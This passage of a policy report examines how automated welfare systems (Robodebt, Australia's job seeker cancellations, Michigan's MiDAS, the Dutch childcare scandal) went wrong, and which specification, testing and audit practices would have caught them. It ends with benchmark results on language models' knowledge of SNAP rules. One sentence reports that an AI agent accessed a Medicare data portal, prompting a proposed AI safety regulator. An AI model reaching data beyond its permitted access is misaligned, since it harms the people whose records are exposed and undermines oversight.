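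A list can't help with an assumption that nobody notices. A developer can look for hidden assumptions by taking each outcome the law requires and asking what must be true of the world for the specification to produce it. For Universal Credit, asking what a person needs before the system will process a claim might have revealed the assumption about National Insurance numbers.

### Leaving each "may" to a person

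To protect discretion, an analyst searches the statute for "may" and for phrases that call for judgement, such as "reasonable excuse". Someone then has to read each result, because some uses of "may" only allow a claimant to do something. For each choice the statute leaves to an official, the specification names the official who will make it and requires the program to stop until that official has recorded a decision with reasons. In its guidance, the Commonwealth Ombudsman tells agencies to avoid automating discretions until they have independent outside legal advice.

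The practice of naming a decision-maker for every "may" in the specification fits the job seekers' cancellations best. Services Australia noticed the new wording in April 2021 but did not pursue the matter after DEWR explained that it intended no change. Had this practice been required, DEWR's explanation could not have settled the question, because the entry for section 42AF(2) would still have been blank.

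An official can also make the choice without considering the individual case. The amended section lists no factors to consider, so a busy official could click "cancel" every time. Robodebt's compliance officers had even less freedom, because their instructions required them to use the average.

DEWR is now sorting its powers in roughly this way. In the August 2026 statement *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the department's Secretary, Simon Duggan, says cancellations under section 42AF(2) will stay on hold until safeguards are ready, which DEWR expects in the first quarter of 2027. The government has promised human involvement in key decisions where the law requires it, so someone has to establish which provisions require it. If DEWR published a list of its penalty powers and who exercises each one, welfare groups could check its work.

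### Declaring whether a plan needs new law

Australian government departments use a New Policy Proposal to ask ministers to fund a plan. Robodebt's proposal came with a checklist that already covered whether the plan needed new law, but the answer given was wrong. The Royal Commission therefore asked for more than a yes or no. Recommendation 15.1 requires a statement on whether the plan needs a change in the law to operate lawfully, separate from any law needed to authorise the spending. Under 15.2, the department attaches its legal advice. Under 15.3, the department states whether the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's in-house legal service, has reviewed the advice and agrees with it. Recommendation 15.4 requires wording specific enough to show which legal risks the advice covers and who gave it.

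Together, these steps would have caught Robodebt in early 2015. LSJ reports that the minister for human services, Marise Payne, was briefed on 16 January that the plan, then called "PAYG clean-up", might need new legislation. Scott Morrison received a similar warning the next month. If the 2014 advice had been attached to the Cabinet proposal, deleting the mention of averaging from the text would not have hidden the objection.

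The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) accepts recommendation 15.2 only in principle, arguing that short summaries will help ministers more than complete legal advice. Ministers have limited time, but the response makes the department proposing a plan responsible for presenting the legal information, and in 2015 officials in that position left the legal problem out. Attaching the complete advice to the summary would have met both concerns.

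Officials can also avoid the requirement by not asking for advice, since 15.2 and 15.3 apply only to advice that exists. Malisa Golightly preferred not to ask in 2017. The government's response to 15.1 partly closes this gap, because a department that has been unable to determine whether a plan needs new law must now say so clearly.

A statement of this kind would have missed the 2022 amendment, which was itself a new law. DEWR needed to ask the reverse question, whether the new law required new software. According to Duggan, DEWR now has a protocol with Services Australia that sets out each agency's role in developing legislation. The protocol will prevent a repeat only if it requires someone to state in writing whether a new law requires new software.

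### Exclusions the program can apply

A program can't follow a policy of sparing vulnerable people unless it can identify them. Recommendation 11.1 is that Services Australia document who it intends to exclude from a compliance process and, unless there is a technical obstacle, put the exclusion mechanism in the technical specification. That means stating which database field the program reads, when it reads it, and what it does if the field is empty.

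The next two recommendations show how such an exclusion can fail. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Services Australia record circumstances that make it hard for someone to deal with a compliance review, even if their payment does not require them to look for work, and remove any feature that lets a vulnerability marker expire automatically. If a program skips only people with a current marker, it will pursue someone whose marker expired last month. Disclosing a vulnerability to the agency is mostly voluntary, so the files will always miss some people.

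Even a perfect exclusion for job seekers with a recorded vulnerability could have protected at most about 240 of the people whose payments DEWR unlawfully cancelled. The software would still have cancelled the others' payments.

The government accepted recommendation 11.1 but promised to record exclusions in "business process specifications and compliance program documents". The recommendation refers to technical specifications, which programmers are more likely to read.

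### Consulting staff and advocates while the plan can still change

Before the design is final, the project team can show frontline staff and claimants' advocates a few realistic cases and ask what would go wrong. Robodebt's developers could have learned from compliance officers that they used averages rarely and together with other evidence. Advocates could have described casual work, lost payslips and former claimants who had moved house. At that stage, in 2014, at least one official, compliance branch assistant director Tenille Collins, expressed reservations that the proposal was going forward without testing, according to Macdonald.

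Recommendation 12.3 calls for the government to consult peak advocacy bodies, the national organisations that speak for claimants' groups, before it implements changes to the social security system. That could still be too late. Once the 2015 budget had counted the savings, advocates might have won clearer letters but would have struggled to get averaging removed. Consulting outsiders earlier is difficult because the government keeps Cabinet documents confidential. But the department can consult its own staff at any time, and advocates don't need to see the plan to explain how claimants work and live.

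Under Recommendation 11.4, Services Australia should document which vulnerable groups each compliance programme may affect and how the agency will deal with them, and should consult advocates in the process. The government responded by listing existing forums and promising to keep seeking advice, but it did not specifically promise the document.

General warnings may not be enough to catch a specific failure. The Ombudsman says advocacy groups had raised the risks of automation since the Targeted Compliance Framework began, and that submissions to a parliamentary inquiry on the 2022 amendments raised them again. Parliament responded by requiring the Digital Protections Framework. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2026) consulted the public on a draft in September 2026, more than four years later, and was still considering the feedback in October. A general warning would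 not have directed anyone to section 42AF(2), because advocates would have needed to see the business rules to point to it.

In Michigan, consulting staff could even have strengthened the case for automation, because their objections might have looked like the reluctance to find fraud that the agency's consultant wanted to overcome.

### Writing the law and the software together

In an approach called rules as code, legal drafters, policy officials and programmers write a law and its software at the same time. They run example cases through the draft code, and if a result surprises the policy officials, the drafters can still change the bill. Programmers can also work from an existing statute, as the Catala researchers did with French family benefits, but then fixing a bad clause requires an amendment.

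Under the old section 42AF(2), a programmer could write a simple rule that cancelled the payment if someone had persistently failed to do their tasks and had no reasonable excuse. Once "may" replaced "must", those conditions no longer determined the result, and the programmer would have to ask who decides whether to cancel. If DEWR's lawyers, policy team and programmers had worked together in 2021, the lawyers would have learned that the cancellations were automatic, and the policy team would have learned what "may" meant.

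Example cases might also have exposed the gap in New Zealand's Act. Suppose an official had written down that a pensioner who does not return the form should keep the Winter Energy Payment. Code that followed the bill would have stopped the payment, and the mismatch would have shown up before the bill passed. But someone would have had to think of that case in the roughly five weeks Parliament took to pass the bill.

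Robodebt involved no new law, so drafters would have had no reason to join the project. Programmers who started from the Act would still have found that they needed a pay figure for each fortnight, while the tax record gave only a total. Averaging the total fills that gap, but a joint team would have had to defend that choice to people who knew the Act.

The approach is risky when the team misreads the law, because the code then applies the mistake to everyone until a court or tribunal corrects it. The risk is the same whether people or language models write the code.

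### Verdicts on the four main cases

In the table, "yes" means an honest use of the practice should have exposed the main fault before it harmed people. "Partly" means the practice would have exposed some of the fault, protected some of the people, or worked only under certain conditions.

| Practice | Robodebt | Targeted Compliance Framework | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
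| Statute table | Yes: the Act counts income by fortnight | Yes, if staff recheck it after each amendment | Yes: the law required intent | Partly: it would have challenged the citizenship factor, but courts backed full recovery |
| Tested assumptions | Yes: few claimants had steady pay | Partly: only if staff had listed "the law requires cancellation" and rechecked it | Yes: returned letters gave silence another explanation | Partly: files would have shown small errors causing large debts |
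| Every "may" left to a person | No: officers still had to use the average | Yes: the amendment created a choice | Partly: only if the search included "intentional" | No: until 2019 the highest court saw no choice |
| Statement on new law | Yes, with the 2014 advice attached | No: the plan was a new law | Partly: it could have recorded the policy head's objection | No: the courts held that the law already required full recovery |
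| Exclusions in the specification | Partly: only for the groups listed | Partly: for up to a quarter of those affected | Partly: it could have held cases with returned mail | No: the law had no hardship clause |
| Early consultation | Yes: officers knew the limits of averages | Partly: advocates' warnings were general | Yes: staff knew that letters were coming back | Partly: parents could have described the harm but not changed the law |
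| Rules as code | Partly: the Act needs figures the tax record lacks | Yes: a programmer must ask who chooses | Partly: the code would have needed a finding of intent | Partly: example families would have shown MPs the likely debts |

The Dutch column has no "yes" because these practices mostly compare software with the law, and the courts had approved the harshest part of the Dutch system.

Exposing a fault does not ensure that anyone corrects it. Robodebt has more "yes" verdicts than any other case, but an official willing to remove mention of averaging from a Cabinet proposal could also have falsified a statute table. The practices would probably have made more difference to the job seekers' cancellations, where there is no known concealment.

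### The recommendations by 2026

The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) gives the status of each recommendation in November 2024.

| Recommendation | Response | Status in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 11.1 Exclusions in technical specifications | Accepted | Ongoing |
| 11.4 Document and consult on vulnerable groups | Accepted | Ongoing |
| 12.3 Consult peak advocacy bodies | Accepted | Ongoing |
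| 15.1 State whether the plan needs new law | Accepted | Implemented |
| 15.2 Attach legal advice | Accepted in principle, with summaries instead | Implemented |
| 15.3 State whether the Government Solicitor agrees | Accepted | Implemented |
| 15.4 Use specific wording on legal risks | Accepted | Implemented |
| 15.5 Document assumptions and their sources | Accepted | Ongoing |
| 15.6 Give Finance that documentation | Accepted | Implemented |

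The government had finished changing what ministers see before they approve a plan, but most of the changes to how agencies design programmes were still under way. It also counted 15.6 as implemented and 15.5 as ongoing, but Finance can hardly test documentation that the agencies have not yet learned to produce.

In July 2025, ACOSS complained in *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on* that some recommendations remained unfinished. After the 2026 corruption findings, The Greens made the same complaint in *Robodebt architects get away scot-free; dodgy welfare compliance and debt recovery continues*, citing a time limit on debt recovery among other examples. The 2024 table is therefore the best guide to these nine.

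The Royal Commission did not recommend a table linking code to statute, or leaving every decision governed by a statutory "may" to a person. Its nearest recommendation is 17.1, which would make business rules available to independent experts. The Ombudsman's guidance on discretion and on testing software against legislation is closer to these practices.

### What the practices cost

The Department of Social Services' *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission* puts new funding for all the recommendations at $22.1 million over four years, plus $4.8 million a year ongoing. The 2026 class action settlement alone could cost $548.5 million. If the reforms reduced the chance of another settlement that size by about four percentage points, the expected saving would roughly equal the $22.1 million. This comparison is rough because the funding also pays for reforms unrelated to specifications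 and may not cover much of the staff time needed to check each rule. The comparison also leaves out the harm to claimants.

Every project has to do the specification work, including those that would have gone well without it. According to Albiston and colleagues, large companies can afford to build their own tools for complying with privacy law, but smaller ones often ignore the requirements. Small public agencies could face a similar problem. A sensible compromise would be to start with the rules that can stop a payment, create a debt or lead to an accusation of fraud.

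Albiston and colleagues also describe "symbolic compliance", in which an organisation's practices do not match its public claims or audit reports. A team under pressure could finish the code first and then cite whichever section looks closest. This is harder if an independent lawyer compares the wording, but the lawyer needs enough time and the authority to reject a rule.

### Can anyone specify an open-textured law?

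Lawyers call a term open-textured if it has clear cases but no sharp boundary. "Reasonable excuse" is an example, because nobody can list in advance every excuse that should count. Critics can fairly object that such terms make a complete specification of benefit law impossible.

Even the fortnightly income rule, which looks exact, has been disputed up to the High Court, so no developer in 2015 could have written down a settled version of it. Matthew Chaplin, a Youth Allowance recipient, mistakenly reported his net pay instead of his gross pay, using weekly payslips that did not line up with his benefit fortnights. The government could establish that he had received certain income but not in which fortnight he had earned it. The Lawyer Mag's *High Court clarifies income apportionment rules in youth allowance debt case* explains that he argued such income could not count at all. The Federal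 Court accepted the government's reading in July 2025, and the Department of Social Services (2025) announced that there was now "certainty to the legal position". The case then went to the High Court, which gave judgment in June 2026.

But in Chaplin's case, officials could not assign the income to a fortnight, whereas Robodebt averaged people's pay before anyone had asked the employer for the details. Amato's café supplied them within a week. A specification can mark a real uncertainty as unresolved and require that a person handle the affected cases. Albiston and colleagues likewise suggest that domain experts can help bridge the gap between changing, ambiguous tax law and payroll software.

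Open texture also does little to excuse MiDAS or the job seekers' cancellations. People can disagree about what counts as intent, but a missing reply does not prove it, and "may" plainly gives an official a choice that "must" does not. The objection is strongest in the Dutch case, where the highest court changed its reading of the recovery rule in 2019. Nobody writing a specification in 2013 could have predicted that ruling, but they could have noted where lower courts disagreed with the strict reading. That would have given the tax authority's lawyers a reason to seek an earlier review of the rule.

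## Testing and oversight practices and which failures they would have caught

A team that writes its specification carefully can still misread the Act or miss a later amendment. Checks on the finished system, before launch or while it is running, give the agency another chance to find these mistakes. How much they find depends mostly on what the checkers compare the system's decisions with.

### Test cases with answers from the statute

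A test case pairs an invented claim with the result the software should produce. Testers often take that result from the business rules. DEWR did so before each release of its job seeker software, so the automatic cancellations would have passed its tests. If a lawyer instead works out the result from the Act, without looking at the business rules, the software can fail the same test.

| Invented case | Correct result in law | What the system did |
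|---|---|---|
| Robodebt: someone earns full wages for half the year, then gets benefits with no income, and does not answer the letter | No debt without evidence of pay in the benefit fortnights | Averaged the wages and raised a debt |
| Targeted Compliance Framework, after April 2022: someone in the Penalty Zone misses a third task, a morning appointment, without an excuse but turns up that afternoon | An official decides whether to cancel | Cancelled the payment |
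| MiDAS: wage records conflict, and the post office returns the agency's letter | No finding of fraud without evidence of intent | Found fraud |
| New Zealand: a pensioner does not return the form | Suspend the winter payment | Suspended it |
| Dutch childcare benefits: parents cannot document €500 of €10,000 | Before October 2019, reclaim all €10,000 | Reclaimed it |

The first three systems would fail their tests. The Robodebt test needs an independent lawyer to set the expected result, because the scheme's designers would have entered a debt.

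The New Zealand and Dutch systems would have passed testing because both followed the law as it then stood. A Dutch tester could only have reported that a missing €500 invoice cost a family €10,000 and asked whether Parliament had intended that.

### Recalculating a random sample by hand

Test cases cover only the situations someone thought of, but a random sample of real claims can include others. Before launch, the agency can run the system on real files without sending any letters, pick some results at random, and have staff work out the right answers from the evidence and the Act.

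If a share e of all decisions is wrong and staff check n of them, the chance that they happen to pick only correct ones is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If 30% of decisions are wrong, the chance that a random sample of 20 contains no errors is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%. Catching rarer errors requires larger samples.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Chance that 20 files contain no error | Files needed for a 95% chance of finding an error |
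|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.08% | 9 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

A large agency can check a sample of 300 files. Before Robodebt, Australian compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, or nearly 400 a week. In Michigan, a much smaller sample would have been enough to find errors. When the state later reviewed the fraud findings that nobody had appealed, it reversed about 70% of them. At that rate, a random sample of five files would have had a 99.76% chance of including at least one wrong finding.

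Sampling is a poor way to check a rule that affects few people. If a rule goes wrong in one claim in 10,000, staff would have to recalculate about 30,000 files to have a 95% chance of finding an error. A lawyer who reads the statute can write one test case for the rule, which would have been a better way to discover that the French benefits simulator lacked the overseas exception.

The formula assumes that staff recognise every error they see. If they recognise only a share d of the errors, the chance of finding nothing becomes

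(1 − e × d)ⁿ

When staff check against the wrong standard, d can be zero. The result is then 1 for any n, so they find nothing even if they check every file. Michigan's staff followed the same decision trees as the software, so a reviewer who used those trees would have confirmed the software's findings.

Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, e was 100%, because every cancellation under section 42AF(2) after April 2022 lacked the choice the law required. One file could therefore have revealed the fault. Someone who read it alongside the Act would have looked for an official's decision to cancel, found none, and asked where officials recorded such decisions. Services Australia's quality checkers reviewed individual decisions, but they assumed the automation was lawful.

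### When to test again

A change in the law should trigger a retest even if the software hasn't changed. If, in April 2022, DEWR had rerun a case like the late arrival, with the expected result taken from the law's new wording, it could have prevented all the unlawful cancellations.

Court rulings can also change the expected result. In June 2026 the High Court dismissed Matthew Chaplin's appeal about his Youth Allowance debt. As Carney explains, the court held that if an official knows when someone received income but cannot establish when they earned it, the income counts in the fortnight they received it. Before the ruling, the most accurate expected result for such a case was "unresolved". In October 2019, Dutch testers would likewise have had to replace the €10,000 in the table with a proportionate sum.

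### A stopping rule set in advance

Errors can also appear when neither the law nor the code has changed, for example because a database has gone out of date. An agency can catch these by continuing to check samples of decisions after launch, with a rule for when to suspend the system. Suppose it rechecks 100 random decisions a week and suspends the system if five or more are wrong. If the true error rate is 1%, the rule causes a false alarm about once every five or six years. If the true rate is 10%, the rule has a 98% chance of suspending the system in the first week.

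The agency should set its error limit before it has any results, because officials who have promised savings may find reasons to tolerate a high error rate. It can also set limits on things other than errors. In Robodebt's 2015 pilots, far fewer people responded than the budget had assumed. If the department had agreed to expand the scheme only once the response rate matched the budget, the scheme would not have gone past the pilots, even with the legal question unsettled. In New Zealand, a ban on suspending anyone whose returned form was still waiting to be processed would have protected people in the backlog, but not the pensioners whose winter payment the Act did not protect.

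Services Australia promised in 2025 to test automation offline before using it and to pause any system immediately if it stopped meeting "assurance and governance requirements". The agency set no numerical threshold, so it still has to decide for itself when a system no longer meets them.

### Who bears the loss while a doubt is unresolved

A serious doubt about a rule can take months to resolve. During that time, claimants bear the loss if the agency keeps applying a rule that turns out to be flawed, and the government bears it if the agency pauses a rule that turns out to be sound.

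The best argument for pausing first is that claimants can afford the loss much less easily than the government can. The job seekers each lost at least four weeks of benefit. DEWR let the cancellations continue for ten months after the first warning. If the 985 cancellations came at a steady rate, about 360 fell in that period. Compensation has averaged about $1,445 a person, so continuing to pay all 360 might have cost around $520,000. The main drawbacks of an unnecessary pause would have been that expense and a weaker incentive for job seekers to do their required tasks.

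Pausing a debt costs the government even less, since it can collect the money later. In 2016 Parliament repealed the six-year limit on recovering these debts, so a valid debt would not expire during a pause. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommends restoring the limit, which would make very long pauses riskier for the government. Its recommendation 18.1 would also stop Services Australia from pursuing a disputed debt unless the law expressly allows it. That would protect people who dispute their debts, but most people with Robodebt debts never reached a tribunal.

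Pausing can hurt claimants too. If a rule turns out to be lawful, some claimants will have been overpaid for longer and will owe more. A pause on all reviews would also delay money for people the agency had underpaid. And officials have a reason not to record their doubts if they know that a written doubt can halt a programme.

A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. The agency would pause only the step that takes money away, and only when a court or tribunal ruling, a lawyer's advice or a sample of cases provides a specific reason to doubt every case decided the same way. Someone outside the programme would decide when to resume. Officials could still avoid asking lawyers for advice, but they could not stop an outside auditor from raising doubts based on a sample.

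Carney reports that the Australian agencies suspended debt recovery fairly promptly after a 2024 tribunal ruling on income apportionment. In Britain, by his account, the government refused to change Universal Credit after adverse findings about its treatment of irregular earnings, because rebuilding the system would have cost too much.

### Publishing the rules

If an agency publishes its business rules, outside experts can compare them with the law. Robodebt's workings were so secret that even the lawyers in the two Federal Court challenges did not know the finer details. If the rules had been published in 2015, the argument over averaging could have started more than a year earlier. It might not have ended any sooner, since the government kept the scheme going for almost three years after the objections became public. Publishing business rules would also have given welfare lawyers a chance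 to spot the conflict behind the job seekers' cancellations.

Stewart proposes letting people rerun their own case with different inputs, without seeing the code. Someone whose debt was calculated by averaging income could have changed the yearly total and the job dates, seen how the debt changed, and worked out the formula. But access to evidence does not help when the law blocks the claim. In all six of Stewart's cases against online platforms, the challengers had full access to the algorithm and lost because American law gives platforms immunity. Dutch parents would have faced a similar problem before October 2019.

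The main argument against publication is that it helps people cheat. In 2024 the Attorney-General's Department asked the public how to balance transparency about automated decisions against the need to protect sensitive information. Carney thinks this is the wrong question in welfare. He wants people to be able to see the code on request, and the government to build its own system if no vendor will sell one on those terms.

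The worry about cheating is more reasonable for rules that select claims for checking than for rules that calculate a payment. If people know officials check every claim above $1,000, some will claim $999. But knowing how the agency spreads a year's pay over fortnights doesn't help anyone cheat. An agency could therefore publish all its calculation rules and show its selection rules only to an auditor.

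Neither reason for secrecy applies well to the Job Seeker Classification Instrument, an Australian algorithm that decides how much help an unemployed person gets from employment services. The government has kept its basis secret and released no data on its accuracy, and people cannot appeal its result to the tribunal. In May 2026 the government said it would replace the instrument.

### An independent auditor

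Outside auditors can find this kind of fault, as the US Department of Labor and Michigan's Auditor General both did with MiDAS. But the first of their findings came in November 2015, two years after the system went live and three months after the agency had stopped making automatic fraud findings. To prevent much harm, an auditor needs to start sampling at launch.

An oversight body must also be willing to use its powers. Since Robodebt, Parliament has required agencies to help the Commonwealth Ombudsman and widened the office's access to records, but Carney notes that the office did not use some of the powers it already had when it investigated Robodebt. The Ombudsman's 2025 investigation of the cancellation of job seekers' payments was much better, although DEWR had already told the office about the problem.

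Carney favours a design by the legal scholars Benedict Sheehy and Yee-Fui Ng, in which one body would review individual cases and monitor systems continuously. Such a body would probably have caught Robodebt, MiDAS and the cancellations. In the Dutch case, it would have had to accept the courts' reading of the recovery rule.

### Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 in December 2026

In recommendation 17.1, the Royal Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, and it listed three protections for people affected by them. In recommendation 17.2, it asked the government to consider a body to monitor and audit the systems. The government accepted both recommendations in November 2023. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, it agreed only to consider the framework and the auditor, so it could meet that commitment without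 creating either.

| What the Royal Commission asked for | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A legal framework (17.1) | Promised in July 2026; a private member's bill is before Parliament |
| A clear path to review (17.1) | A new tribunal, which can also refer systemic problems |
| Plain-language information on websites (17.1) | Statements about AI, and a privacy duty from 10 December |
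| Business rules and algorithms open to experts (17.1) | No general requirement |
| A body to audit automated decisions (17.2) | Not established |

The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework from November 2024 to January 2025 and received more than 40 submissions. The consultation paper did not cover enforcement, and the government did not return to the subject until July 2026, when ministers promised to develop a framework led by the Attorney-General.

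The independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September. According to a machine-written summary on OPAX, a site that tracks Parliament, the bill would create a public register of automated systems, let the Ombudsman audit them, and generally forbid agencies to automate discretion (*Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026). If the exceptions are narrow, that ban would cover the job seekers' cancellations.

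Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) argues that the problem is current. It says that for most of a year an algorithm decided older people's aged care funding and staff could not override it. The government then allowed overrides only for "clearly incorrect" results. This account comes from a politician promoting a bill. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported that the government had still made no commitment to safeguards, which suggests that the July promise carried little weight.

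In November the government proposed an AI safety regulator after an AI agent accessed a Medicare data portal, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. A regulator would satisfy 17.2 only if it could audit agencies' own decisions, including those made by simple software.

Agencies have made more progress on disclosing that they use automation than on explaining how it works. Since February 2025, most have had to publish a statement about their use of AI. Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, looked for these statements six months later and collected 110, but found none for 30 bodies that may be required to publish one. Nineteen of the statements mostly repeated or paraphrased the government's standard. Fourteen did not mention human oversight, and half of those came from bodies that were using AI. Agencies face no consequences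 for not complying.

Weatherall and colleagues recommended a central list of AI transparency statements, and the Digital Transformation Agency published one in March, *Australian Government AI transparency statements* (2026). It carries a notice that the agency does not validate or endorse the statements. AI statements don't have to mention ordinary arithmetic, so even an excellent one could have left out Robodebt's averaging. In October 2025, the Information Commissioner reviewed 23 agencies' public material on automated decisions in general, not just those involving AI. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that none of the agencies had published guidelines or policies on using automated decisions.

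A duty under the *Privacy Act* that starts on 10 December 2026 covers more systems. Organisations must state in their privacy policies if a computer program uses personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, or to do something closely tied to such decisions. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explains that this can include ordinary software and decisions that a person finalises. The duty would probably have covered Robodebt, but Carney expects it to reveal that an agency uses a program, not how the program works, so people would still not have learned about the averaging.

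### Carney's stress test

Carney imagines two schemes to ask whether Australia's reforms would stop another Robodebt. The first has all of Robodebt's features except its illegality. It could still contain a serious mathematical or factual error, but a court could not end it by declaring it unlawful. The second uses a sophisticated machine-learning or language model and promises ministers similarly appealing savings. He doubts that either would have ended under the old rules without a change of government.

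He then asks whether people would find out how the scheme worked, whether they could challenge the decisions made in their own cases, whether a successful challenge would help others, and whether the government would fix the problem once it was exposed.

People would probably not find out that a program was involved. The government accepted all 56 of the Robodebt Royal Commission's numbered recommendations, at least in principle, but it rejected the Commission's final proposal, to repeal the automatic exemption of Cabinet documents from freedom of information requests. People could request other documents, but they would first have to suspect that a program was involved.

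People could appeal, and agencies can no longer avoid tribunal rulings as easily as they did under Robodebt. But Carney calculates that only about one Robodebt debt in 2,000 reached an external tribunal, or roughly 400 of the 794,000. People had to go through an internal review first, and nobody knows how many won or gave up at that stage. The tribunal therefore saw little of the problem, but the figure doesn't measure how many people complained.

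A successful appeal is now more likely to help others. The tribunal's leaders can refer a systemic problem to ministers, department heads and the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body that the government revived in 2024. The tribunal's first referral, in December 2024, concerned income apportionment, but the Council declined to hold an inquiry. The tribunal did not detect the job seekers' cancellations. After a referral, the department has three months to report what it has done, and no rule guarantees that it will fix the problem. At Robodebt's rate of 20,000 letters a week, a department would send 260,000 more in that time.

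Carney asks the same questions about both schemes, but different checks would suit them. In the lawful scheme, a tribunal would have to apply the law that permitted the error, so most appeals would fail. Publishing the formula would help more, because critics could show that it gave false results. An expert might learn very little from a machine-learning model's published code, so an auditor would do better to recalculate a sample of its decisions. For the lawful scheme, the auditor would have to compare decisions with people's real circumstances, because the decisions would comply with the Act.

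Carney also doubts that checks before launch would help much. Ministers prepare large savings measures in secret, so an agency can't consult the public until the budget has been announced. By then, he argues, consultation usually means asking people to approve a plan the government has already chosen. He thinks public hearings before an independent body would probably work but are politically unrealistic because of their cost and delay. He suggests starting a new scheme as a trial that the agency can change, and having the Department of Finance accept that the savings may shrink.

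His doubts apply less to internal tests, since an agency can recalculate 300 files without making its plan public. But someone independent of the savings target would have to see the results, or officials could withhold them, as they did with the brief on Robodebt's pilots.

Chaney's bill would apply stricter controls to high-risk systems, but Carney opposes basing protections on a risk rating. An official might have rated income apportionment as low risk because each fortnight's error was small, yet the method may have affected around 100,000 debts. Carney would regulate systems by the harm they can do to people on benefits, including the total harm across everyone affected.

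### Assessing whether the institution is ready

Most tests of AI examine the model. Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, propose assessing the organisation that will use it as well. Before a wider launch, a team would check whether:

- the system fits the organisation's approval process and daily work
- the organisation has suitable data and can lawfully share it
- enough qualified people can review the results and override them
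- funding will continue after the pilot
- the legal basis is clear, including how people can challenge a result

The team then decides whether to stop, run only a pilot, or launch more widely. Legara and colleagues set no scores or cut-offs. For example, the team might decide against any launch if authority to share data is unclear, but might still run a small pilot if there are too few trained staff.

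The evidence comes from two projects in a large public school system. One estimates children's body measurements from photographs to help identify those who need a referral. The team built an early model within two months but then spent more than six months negotiating access to other schools. The other project analyses recordings of children reading aloud for signs of learning difficulties. Before that project could expand, reviewers asked for limits on who could see the risk scores, protection against stigmatising labels, and a formal way to refer children for help.

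These cases show that a promising model can stall because an organisation isn't ready. They don't show that the assessment prevents harm, and Legara and colleagues do not present them as validation. They chose the five areas by asking what had held up these projects, so the same projects cannot test the list. A test would assess many systems before launch and then compare their outcomes. The two school projects also stalled before a wide launch, whereas the benefits agencies went ahead.

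The assessment might still have caught some of the benefits failures. New Zealand's ministry had too few staff to process the replies, Dutch officials reviewed high scores without knowing the reasons for them, and MiDAS could not read faxed forms. The assessment would have missed the 2022 amendment unless DEWR had repeated the exercise after launch. Robodebt's designers believed averaging was lawful, so they could have sincerely answered that the legal basis was clear.

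## What makers of general-purpose models know about benefit rules and offices

MiDAS's developers knew which agency would use their software, so they could have visited its mailroom and seen the returned letters. A company that trains a general-purpose language model usually can't do this, because it doesn't know which benefits office, if any, will use the model, or whether the office will use it to answer claimants' questions, summarise files or write code.

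In the formula D, S ⊢ R, an AI company can still do a lot about the requirements, R, because statutes, regulations and many official guides are public, and a model can learn them in training or look them up while it works. The deployer writes much of the specification, S, later, in its instructions to the model. The domain assumptions, D, are mostly about the deployer's own office. An AI company cannot know that a New Zealand ministry has a backlog, so that a missing form may be waiting in a queue, or that a Dutch official will impose a €10,000 debt over a missing €500 invoice. The deployer has to describe its local practice, the current state of its caseload, and what its staff will do with an answer.

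### How well models know the published rules

The most detailed scores concern the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main American food benefit. The federal government funds SNAP, but states run it, and counties or districts run it in ten states, so a family can qualify in one state and not in another. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) contains 459 scenarios from all 50 states, Guam and the Virgin Islands. SNAP policy experts checked the 2,931 criteria that good answers must meet. One model plays the claimant, a second answers, and a third marks the answer. The published scores come from 230 randomly chosen scenarios.

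In June 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 71.7%. Vals AI has since retired that version of the benchmark as saturated, although 71.7% leaves more room for improvement than the term usually implies. On version 1.1, Claude Opus 5 led on 12 October with 76.93%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.90%. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, since Claude Opus 4.8 got 62.1% on the old one and 68.1% on the new one. But within version 1.1, Opus 5 is almost nine points ahead of Opus 4.8, so models are improving on this benchmark.

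These percentages are shares of criteria met, although the June page describes 71.7% as the share of correct answers. An answer can meet three quarters of its criteria and still leave out the deadline that matters most. The marking model was also rather strict. It agreed with experts on about 81% of the 124 criteria they both marked, and it was twice as likely to fail a criterion they had passed as to pass one they had failed, so the true scores may be a few points higher.

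Opus 5, the best model, took about 30 minutes and cost $3.95 per test, while Gemini 3.8 Flash took just over three minutes and scored 65.3%. A claimant using a free chatbot will probably get an answer closer to the faster model's.

Models have improved on at least one question about SNAP eligibility. *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions* reports a test by Propel, a company that builds software for SNAP recipients. In August and September 2025, Propel asked 44 models whether someone with $10,000 in the bank could be eligible. Federal rules limit savings to $3,000, or $4,500 for elderly or disabled people, but 37 states and Washington DC had dropped the limit for most applicants. GPT-3.5 answered that the savings might make the person ineligible, which could have stopped people from applying in most of the country. GPT-5 and several other models named the 13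 states that still had a limit. Some of these models added that Nebraska's limit was $25,000, so the person could qualify there too.

Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval* tested an older group of models on whether a jobless person with $10,000 can get SNAP in Texas, where the answer is no, and in California, where it is yes. Gemini 2.5 Pro got Texas wrong, though the older Gemini 2.0 Flash got it right. OpenAI's models all either answered the California question wrongly or refused to answer it. Today's models are much more capable, but the test shows that a model that is better overall can be worse on one state's rule, and an agency cares mostly about its own state.

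### Where the published rules run out

The experts who reviewed the Public Benefits Bench results found that models consistently struggled when the answer depended on a state, county or local office's procedure, such as how to reschedule a missed interview.

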